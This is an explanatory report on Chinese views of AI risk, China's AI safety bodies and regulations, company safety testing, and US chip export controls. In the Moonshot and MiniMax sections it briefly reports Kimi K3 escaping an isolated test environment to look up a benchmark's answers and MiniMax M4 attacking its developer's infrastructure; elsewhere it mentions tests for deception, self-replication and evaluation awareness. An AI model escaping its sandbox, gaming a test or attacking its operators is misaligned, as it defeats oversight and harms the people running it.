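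A different group distrusts American motives. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, by Arcesati and Creemers, discusses an article in which the Chinese academics Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong argue that the United States uses its lead in AI to maintain its hegemony. Arcesati observed in 2024 that such pessimism had become more common in China since Washington began restricting chip exports. Her observation is one of the few signs that the controls have affected the Chinese debate, but it was her impression and she did not count articles.

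The two academics were objecting to American dominance, not to safety research. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* (2024) reports that some observers go further and suspect that Western "AI doomerism" is a preoccupation of rich countries, or even an attempt to hold back poorer ones. The state media op-ed that accused Washington of conflating AI safety with a blockade expressed a similar suspicion. This suspicion is easy to understand, since the United States warns most loudly about advanced AI while withholding chips from China.

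### How common the worry is

Quotations cannot show how many Chinese experts agree with Yao, and the best-known collection, by Wasil and Durgin, was not designed to. Wasil and Durgin compared public statements by Chinese and American experts and officials. They started with the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) and used it to find further search terms, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They prioritized officials and senior academics who advise the government. In both countries they found people who feared an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, or AI that escapes human control.

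However, Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged such risks, so their results would have left out even an influential Chinese professor who dismissed the subject. They acknowledged this, calling their method subjective and not systematic. Their study shows that serious people in China have voiced these fears in public, and they describe the scholars who fear an existential risk as "some influential minority".

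The *Survey* has the opposite strength, because it asked everyone the same questions. In April 2024 it polled 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, the country's two leading universities, through online forums that only current students can use. It paid each student 3 to 20 yuan.

| Statement or question | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7.5% |
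| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 6% |
| AI will be developed safely without US-China cooperation | 25.7% | 60.7% |
| Large-scale AI development should pause worldwide for at least six months | 35.2% | 43.3% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.3% | 63.7% |

The students were optimistic about AI and in favour of regulating it, and few of them feared for humanity. When they ranked possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults also put AI last in a nearly identical poll, so this ranking is less distinctively Chinese than it may seem. When asked which AI risk concerned them most, the students chose existential risk second most often, after surveillance and loss of privacy. Apparently many of them thought existential risk was unlikely but worse than most other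 AI risks.

The sample is weak evidence about China as a whole and no direct evidence about officials' views. The students also had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, which might have made some of them cautious in their answers. The Jamestown Foundation notes that the answers on regulation and on cooperation with the United States, the two most political questions, matched the government's preferences.

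Newer figures on extreme risk are hard to find. Tsinghua CISS publishes an annual survey of Chinese opinion, most recently for 2025, but it covers international security in general. Xue said in July 2026 that China was still among the countries most positive about AI, but he didn't cite a poll. The students surveyed in 2024 answered before DeepSeek's R1 model made Chinese AI famous and before agents became common, and their views could have shifted in either direction since.

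### CnAISDA

In February 2025 the scientists who worry about extreme risk gained their own organisation, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Sources disagree about when it began because its name was in use before the organisation existed. In a speech at the United Nations in September 2024, Zeng showed a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that a website with the same Chinese name was online that month. But the site listed no people or institutions, and experts in Beijing were still saying that autumn that China had not announced a counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes.

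CnAISDA launched on 11 February 2025, alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. The best record of the launch is *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), by Xue's institute at Tsinghua, which helped to organise it. In its 2026 account of the July workshop, the institute also says that CnAISDA "officially launched" in February 2025. Planning clearly started earlier, but the organisation itself dates from the launch.

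It has eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng works
- BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), also under the industry ministry

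Unlike the others, CCID has done little work on AI. It coordinates more than twenty bodies, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide support services, or to represent industrial development among people who mostly talk about safety. The organisation's name also balances safety and development, with "safety" first in the English version and "development" first in the Chinese.

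The British and American institutes began as new government bodies that test models themselves. Britain's started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. In June 2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Some of its members test models, including for whether the models would help a user make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. CnAISDA is a network of eight institutions, and Canada and France also built their institutes as networks. Spreading the role across eight institutions also let the government avoid choosing among several groups that wanted it.

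CnAISDA's authority is even less clear. Fu wrote that it was "established with government support", and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that an official of the NDRC, the economic planning agency, has publicly confirmed its status. DigiChina found no clear sign that it was a government office. Singer and colleagues saw few signs that it would take on regulatory work at home. They think the government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions, and call it "a passport to important conversations". Its 2026 workshop fits that description. More than 70 people, some from Britain and the United States, came to discuss tests and mutual recognition of safety standards.

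American export controls directly affect CnAISDA because BIS has put one of its members, BAAI, on the Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may send to listed organisations. This could make it harder for Americans to work with CnAISDA's members, even on safety.

### Joint statements and unofficial talks

The scientists' main forum with foreigners is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin founded with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. It has met five times, in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026. The Oxford participants asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wanted governments to define red lines that would trigger the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed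 them. The Beijing statement warned of catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes".

Yao and Zhang both signed the London statement (Tsinghua IIIS, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026). It is more urgent and more specific, predicting that people with very limited means will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year and that biological misuse will follow. It gives the United States and China a particular responsibility to coordinate. According to the text published by Zhang's institute (Tsinghua AIR, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤*, 2026), governments and developers should agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing and a delayed release, and put them in a "legal compact" because voluntary commitments are not enough.

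The London statement also says that the safeguards on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are fragile and routinely bypassed, and that releasing such a model cannot be undone. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and Fu had defended open development in Paris against Bengio's objections. Yao and Zhang therefore signed advice that would be inconvenient for Chinese companies, which makes their signatures harder to dismiss as public relations. The statement does not mention chips or export controls.

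Chinese participation now extends beyond a few famous professors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its priorities include tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. Xue, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou were among the 14 members of the steering committee, and people from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and CAICT contributed alongside staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. But everyone took part as an individual, so their contributions do not commit their employers.

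Track 2 talks, which are unofficial meetings between experts, deal more with security policy. CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds on AI since October 2019. They have spent a lot of time defining terms. In February 2025 the two sides exchanged 20 terms and defined nine of them. A year later in Munich they were still clarifying what "loss of control" meant, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round* (2026). The definition matters because governments that use the phrase differently could sign an agreement and later find they had agreed to different things.

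R. David Edelman of MIT, a former US official who takes part in the talks, said in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that they are meant to let experts explore where policies might overlap while their governments keep "total deniability". He hoped the experts have better ideas than diplomats, but did not claim they have better access. Ryan Hass, who also takes part, said that several meetings can go by without apparent progress before one achieves a lot.

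### Whether any of this changed policy

There is plenty of evidence that scientists have access to Chinese leaders, but politicians can meet prominent scientists for the publicity without taking their advice. Besides Zheng's briefing and Xi's letter to Yao, Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, met the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who warns of extinction from AI, in July 2025. But according to the Shanghai government's account, *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city's development.

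Some of the advisers' ideas later appeared in official statements, but this doesn't show that the advisers influenced policy, because they could as easily have taken the wording from officials. Xue's committee wrote in 2021 that AI should always be under human control, and Xi said almost the same in 2026. At its launch, CnAISDA circulated a document that called for early warning thresholds for AI that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks", and the Politburo called for risk warning two months later. Singer and colleagues cite the Politburo session as a sign that CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership. But China's UN ambassador had already asked for early warning in 2023, and "controllable" was an official word for AI well before Xi's speech.

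The case for expert influence is stronger on nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States and China?* reports that talks between Brookings and CISS produced agreements on the importance of human control over nuclear decisions. Xi and Biden then publicly committed to the same principle in November 2024. The experts may have shown each government that the other would accept the idea, which is the purpose of Track 2 talks. Still, officials could easily have reached the idea themselves, and it required neither country to give up much.

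The scientists' and advisers' influence is easiest to trace in what companies have promised. In May 2024, developers at a summit in Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and one Chinese company, Zhipu, joined them. That December, a Chinese industry alliance released its own safety commitments, which 17 companies signed. In July 2025, CAICT and other CnAISDA members presented a new version at a session CnAISDA hosted. According to Secrss (2025), it added clauses on international cooperation and the risks of frontier AI. The commitments are voluntary, however, so they don't show influence over what the state requires.

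Chinese leaders also choose whom to hear, and may promote scientists whose warnings already suit a policy of monitoring AI while developing it quickly. The scientists' influence would be clearer if leaders took advice that required them to give something up. In April 2026, the London signatories asked for a legal compact that could delay the release of powerful models. Xi did not take up the idea when he spoke in Shanghai three months later.

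## What China does at home about AI risk, and what it puts first

The Chinese state already has the power to block the public release of an AI model. Since August 2023, companies have had to register a chatbot with the CAC before offering it to the Chinese public, and in practice registration works as an approval. The scientists who asked for a legal compact in London wanted governments to use this kind of power against models that could do catastrophic harm. Chinese regulators mostly use it to control what chatbots say.

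### What a chatbot has to pass

China has no single AI law, according to *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper. The main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes almost any general chatbot, needs a security assessment. The developer assesses its own model or hires someone to do so, then sends the results to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which reviews them before the central office does.

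For the assessment, TC260's Basic Safety Requirements, in the 2024 version that CSET translated, require staff to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The developer also writes at least 2,000 test questions and puts 1,000 of them to the model, which must answer at least 90% acceptably. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and answer at least 95% of a set of permitted ones. Some of the permitted questions are about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass with a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics at all.

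The questions must cover the 31 risks TC260 lists. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", a category that includes subversion, terrorism and violence. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences, seven are violations of people's rights, and two are about unreliable answers in specialised fields such as medicine. None is about biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, although a careful developer might include some questions about weapons under terrorism.

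In an introductory passage, TC260 asked developers to watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for people using generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test questions or pass mark for any of these risks.

The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore use a powerful model internally, for example to help build the next one, without registering it. Researchers who fear loss of control worry a lot about such internal use, which better tests of public chatbots wouldn't cover.

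China's AI enforcement in 2026 has mostly dealt with issues other than existential risk. Labelling and new rules for particular sectors drove the year's enforcement, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). For example, the CAC penalised apps including the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI for failing to label AI-generated content properly (Mills, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, 2026). In July, the authorities began building a safety benchmark that addresses concerns including data leaks and hallucinations (Chen, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, 2026).

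Still, if a Chinese model proves as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, regulators will already have a way to stop its release, as Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) points out. They could add a biological or cyber test to the existing assessment. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn voluntary guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. China's labelling standards took effect within months of appearing in a draft plan.

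China requires companies to get approval before releasing a model, but its review doesn't cover catastrophic risks such as loss of control. California does nearly the opposite. Its law SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage these risks and to report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. But companies don't need the state's permission to release a model.

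### New rules in 2026

An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and contains the first article on AI in a Chinese national law. In it, the state promises to support AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. The article places no specific duty on developers, but it gives regulators a legal basis for writing rules later. AI Safety in China described it as a sign of continued attention to AI policy.

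China has also begun to plan for AI emergencies. Its national emergency plan has mentioned AI safety since a revision in February 2025, and a standard on responding to AI incidents followed later that year. These measures are useful preparation for an accident, but they involve little that would slow companies down beforehand.

Some binding rules come closer to the dangers that worry Yao and Zeng. China's science ethics rules require a second review by outside experts for certain projects, including highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health, according to *AI laws and regulation in China*, a guide by the law firm CMS. The wording suits a medical or driving system better than a general-purpose model, though an ambitious regulator could probably stretch it to cover one. The Supreme People's Court has also issued an opinion on liability, which Yablonskaya's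 *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor* (2026) summarises. Someone harmed by software such as a chatbot must show that the provider was at fault, but developers and providers have a higher duty of care when a system is more autonomous. This could make companies more careful with agents, though lawsuits would be of little use after a catastrophe.

The most relevant new rule, which the commerce and science ministries proposed on 16 October 2026, would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of controlled exports. The draft would ban the export of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict the export of AI-assisted tools for finding software vulnerabilities. In 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview on the Phoenix news site, the commerce ministry's spokesperson said that terrorists or other hostile groups could use such tools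 against critical infrastructure. The spokesperson said the purpose was to keep AI always under human control, which is almost exactly what Xi had said in Shanghai.

Part of the measure is already binding. Until the final catalogue takes effect, a company must register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there or comes under foreign ownership, according to the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026). It must report who will receive the technology, where, for what use and at roughly what price. The announcement's summary of the registration form doesn't mention safety tests.

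Safety is unlikely to be the only motive. The same draft covers 12 solar technologies, which have nothing to do with AI safety, as well as five in biomedicine and designs for advanced AI chips. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said that updating the catalogue was necessary for national security and to prevent "the outflow of core technologies". The rule against exporting AI malware is a safety measure, but it is part of a catalogue whose main purpose is to protect China's technological advantages.

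The ministries also took care not to obstruct business. Technology that is already public is exempt, and a company that wants to open-source a model can get an automatic licence. The controls do not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. By 22 October, six days after the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad (ChinaTechNews, *China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). An account linked to the state broadcaster said companies could continue commercialising their models "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026).

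No published rule yet requires Chinese developers to test frontier models for biological misuse, cyberattack or loss of control before releasing them at home, though that may change. In November 2026 officials said they were preparing standards to cover AI safety from development through deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of news reports. The reports describe the standards as partly a response to the possibility that AI could escape human control, but give no date for them.

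### What the state pays for

The policies for growth have deadlines and numerical targets. In August 2025 the State Council published the "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, science, consumption, public services and government. Its targets are more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, although it doesn't define how to measure adoption. Safety is the last of the plan's eight supporting tasks. It overlaps heavily with the Politburo's list from April, but has no numerical target.

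The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues in the same direction, with a target of raising the core digital industries' share of the economy to 12.5%. In its October 2025 proposals for the plan, the Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in technologies such as semiconductors, and for full implementation of AI Plus. It also called for better AI laws and ethical rules.

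Much of the money goes to chips. The third phase of the national semiconductor fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. A national AI investment fund followed in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. Beijing has published no comparable figure for AI safety research.

China's heavy spending on chips is poor evidence that it cares unusually little about AI risk, because the United States also prioritizes chips. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion for semiconductors, thousands of times the amount Congress gave the American AI safety institute in 2024, which was about $10 million. The Trump administration later removed "safety" from the institute's name.

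China's support for open-weight models is more distinctive. The AI Plus plan encourages universities to give students credit for open-source work, and Xi endorsed open source in Shanghai. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University says in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) that China also hopes other countries will adopt its models and so become markets for its technology. Growth and safety conflict most directly in this policy, because developers cannot recall published weights even if a model proves dangerous.

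Officials have noticed the conflict. In July 2026 they discussed limiting overseas access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). But the aim was to protect national security and keep control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The same meetings covered tougher penalties for stealing the technology. That month, analysts warned that regulation might soon change, according to Shen's *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026).

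Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues against reading too much into Xi's endorsement. Xi's second point in Shanghai was about control, and the Interim Measures commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". Webster thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two. The October draft supports this view. Open-sourcing would still require a licence, and although the licence would be automatic, the requirement gives the ministries a way to restrict open release later.

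### What laboratories and companies test

Chinese laboratories have the tests that Chinese law lacks. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and effects on society as a whole. Its "yellow line" is an early warning, and a developer whose model crosses it should add safeguards and limit who can use the model. Its "red line" marks an intolerable risk, and crossing it means suspending deployment or development.

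The laboratory applied the framework to leading Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and strategic deception. None had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the laboratory's extreme-risk tests produced results similar to his company's own.

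Those results are old for this field. AI Safety in China reported that by August 2026 the risk indices in Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor, which tracks such risks across models, had risen severalfold. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks still lagged behind the American one. Developers can also ignore the framework, since neither of the organisations that wrote it can stop a release.

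Chinese companies publish little about their own safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The figure makes Chinese practice look somewhat worse than it is, because it goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published such results, and because companies may have run tests privately. But nine in 857 is still very few, and private tests don't help outsiders judge whether a model is safe.

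In the summer of 2025, 18 companies disclosed how they had carried out the industry alliance's voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *China TMT bi-monthly update* (2025).

Practice changed in the second half of 2026. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its model GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, DeepLearning.AI reports in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The staged release was under way by 10 September, and the weights were public by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

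On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy on four risks: cyberattack, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Under the policy, as Liu (2026) describes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek tests every model it plans to open-source without its website's filters, because people who download the weights don't get them. It then grades the model on each risk.

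| Level | Capability in the area of risk | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further analysis against red lines, strict safeguards, approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | As for L2, with evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red line |

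The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and teams such as safety, legal and product. It may also invite outside experts.

The table shows a weakness in the policy. DeepSeek measures its models against other developers' models, so each time a rival releases a stronger open-weight model, the next DeepSeek model can be more dangerous and still count as L1. If every company used this method, their models could all become steadily more dangerous without any one of them seeming to add much risk. OpenAI reasoned similarly in the US in 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar safeguards.

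### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The best-documented case of a Chinese company reducing a model's abilities for safety is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot released on 23 October 2026. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and from the exercises used in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The company said it did not want to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

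Moonshot then compared the model with a version trained without the cuts, using its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The unrestricted version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, so the cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed. But the released version was still far better at hacking than Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, which had solved only 33.3%.

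Moonshot gave DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash a score of 85.7% on the same test, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Kimi would have been better at hacking than DeepSeek's model, but the cuts made it slightly worse. Moonshot therefore did roughly what it promised. It avoided releasing an open model more dangerous than any already available, but it did not try to make Kimi safe by any absolute standard.

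The cuts don't seem to have done Moonshot much harm. The model kept its general coding skills and scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Few customers choose a model for its ability to break into computers, and some businesses may prefer one without it.

Neither news report mentions a state order, and Moonshot presented the decision as its own. The ministries had published their draft controls on AI hacking tools only a week earlier. Moonshot couldn't have removed the data, trained the model and compared two versions in that time, so the published draft did not cause the cuts. However, the commerce ministry's spokesperson said officials had consulted major companies beforehand. If Moonshot was one of them, it would have known that controls were planned.

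Moonshot had other reasons to be careful. In August, Kimi K3 had escaped from an isolated test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. In July, the White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, so it would not want its next model to be used in a major cyberattack. The state probably did not require the cuts, but it may have encouraged them. Either way, the case is better evidence about Moonshot than about the government.

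### Whether safety has ever come first

Delaying the release of a model's weights can help a company's revenue, which makes the delay less of a sacrifice. While Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, anyone who wanted to use the model had to go through Z.ai. MiniMax has gone further with its M4 model, which broke cryptographic schemes that nobody was known to have broken and attacked the company's own infrastructure during development. MiniMax restricted some of these abilities in the public version and will offer them only to approved Chinese research institutions (Ma's *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, 2026). The restriction protects the public and also keeps a valuable capability in China.

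An academic Ma interviewed called the companies' new restrictions "self-initiated". Ma writes for the state-run Global Times, which often presents Chinese companies as responsible, so the quote isn't independent confirmation that the companies acted on their own. But it would be odd for a state newspaper to credit companies with a policy that the government had ordered and could have claimed as its own.

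American companies have recently accepted what look like larger delays. OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, according to Liu. But in December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the US industry should not pause unless a global pause included China. None of the Chinese companies discussed here has announced a delay in training for safety reasons. Their models are generally somewhat behind, though, and a company trying to catch up loses more by waiting.

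The Chinese government has sometimes put safety concerns other than catastrophic risk ahead of growth. In 2026 it banned virtual-partner services for minors and required parental consent for children under 14 to use AI companions. Companies lose customers under these rules, although regulators softened several other requirements in the final version, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. But officials have not publicly blocked or delayed a Chinese model over catastrophic risk, such as the risk that it might help someone build a weapon or might escape its developers' control.

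Chinese regulators have delayed models over political content, even when Chinese companies were far behind their American competitors and anxious to catch up. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, but could not open it to the general public until regulators approved it at the end of August.

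## What the export controls restrict and how China has responded

US export controls give American officials some influence over how much computing power goes into Chinese AI models. BIS, the US agency that controls chip exports, has rewritten its rules repeatedly since October 2022, sometimes to close gaps and sometimes to let more chips through. Since 2025 the Chinese government has also turned away chips that the US government was willing to let companies sell, so the American rules alone no longer determine what Chinese companies can buy.

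### How a chip control works

A typical control requires exporters to get a licence from BIS before sending chips above a performance threshold to listed places or companies. BIS refuses almost every application under a "presumption of denial", but may approve some under "case-by-case review". It can therefore allow or block exports by changing the review policy, without changing the threshold.

China, which for these purposes includes Hong Kong, is in Country Group D:5, the group of countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau (Holland & Knight, 2026), so a Chinese company can't avoid it by taking delivery abroad. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a blacklist of organisations, such as Huawei, that need licences for a much wider range of goods. Its "foreign direct product" rules extend US authority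 to goods made abroad with American technology. Without them, BIS could do little about chips that Nvidia designs in California but has made in Taiwan.

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) uses this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and these operations make up most of the chip's work when it trains or runs an AI model. The formula doubles MacTOPS to count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different lengths roughly comparable.

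Nvidia's H100, for example, can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800.

A buyer could try to get around that threshold by using many small chips instead of a few large ones, so the 2023 rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needs a licence if its density is at least 5.92. A lower band of controls starts at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2.

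| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Performance density | Above the 2023 thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes |
| H100 and H200 | 989 trillion | 15,824 | 19.4 | Yes |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 2,368 | 2.9 | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, and its TPP is 32 points below the lower band. But TPP doesn't measure how fast a chip can read its memory, which often limits how fast a model answers users. The H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does. A Chinese company could therefore legally buy a chip that was poor for training large models but good for running them.

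### From the first rules to the H200

The October 2022 rules covered chips that exceeded the performance threshold and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. They also restricted chipmaking tools and stopped Americans from helping China's most advanced chip factories. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower connections. In October 2023 BIS removed connection speed from the test. This brought both chips under the controls, and Nvidia then designed the H20.

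In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned to restricting China's ability to make its own chips. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to more chipmaking tools and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked next to the processor in an AI chip. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List. The memory control could hurt China more than another limit on Nvidia's chips, because Huawei also needs this memory and Chinese factories had little experience of making it.

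The Biden administration's last major rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have set up worldwide licensing for chips, with easier terms for close allies, and controlled the weights of some advanced models. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule, according to the GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), but the rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere could violate American controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

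In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, this time because of the chip's memory and connection speeds. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. In July the administration reversed the decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Nvidia's H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

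That December, Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has more than six times the H20's TPP but is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained off limits. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of this class.

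The Federal Register text limits a company's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what it ships to customers in the United States. It also requires the exporter to show that the sales will not take factory capacity from American buyers, and the Chinese customer to screen for unauthorised remote users. The chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, and the US government collects a 25% tariff on them.

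### The remote access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that US export controls barred them from buying. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese laboratory, even though Nvidia could not ship the same chips to the laboratory.

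The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies from Macau or the embargoed D:5 countries access to a "significant volume" of computing power. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. The rule mainly targets data centres outside the embargoed countries that serve Chinese companies, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as covering data centres inside them.

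A significant volume means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 758 H200s at 15,824 TPP each, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, or about 32 million TPP, so a rented cluster of that size would need a licence. The count includes "linked" data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster among several buildings. Small customers could still rent freely, and a company might rent several clusters that are not linked. Unlinked clusters would be more useful for answering users than for training a large model, because chips must exchange data constantly during training.

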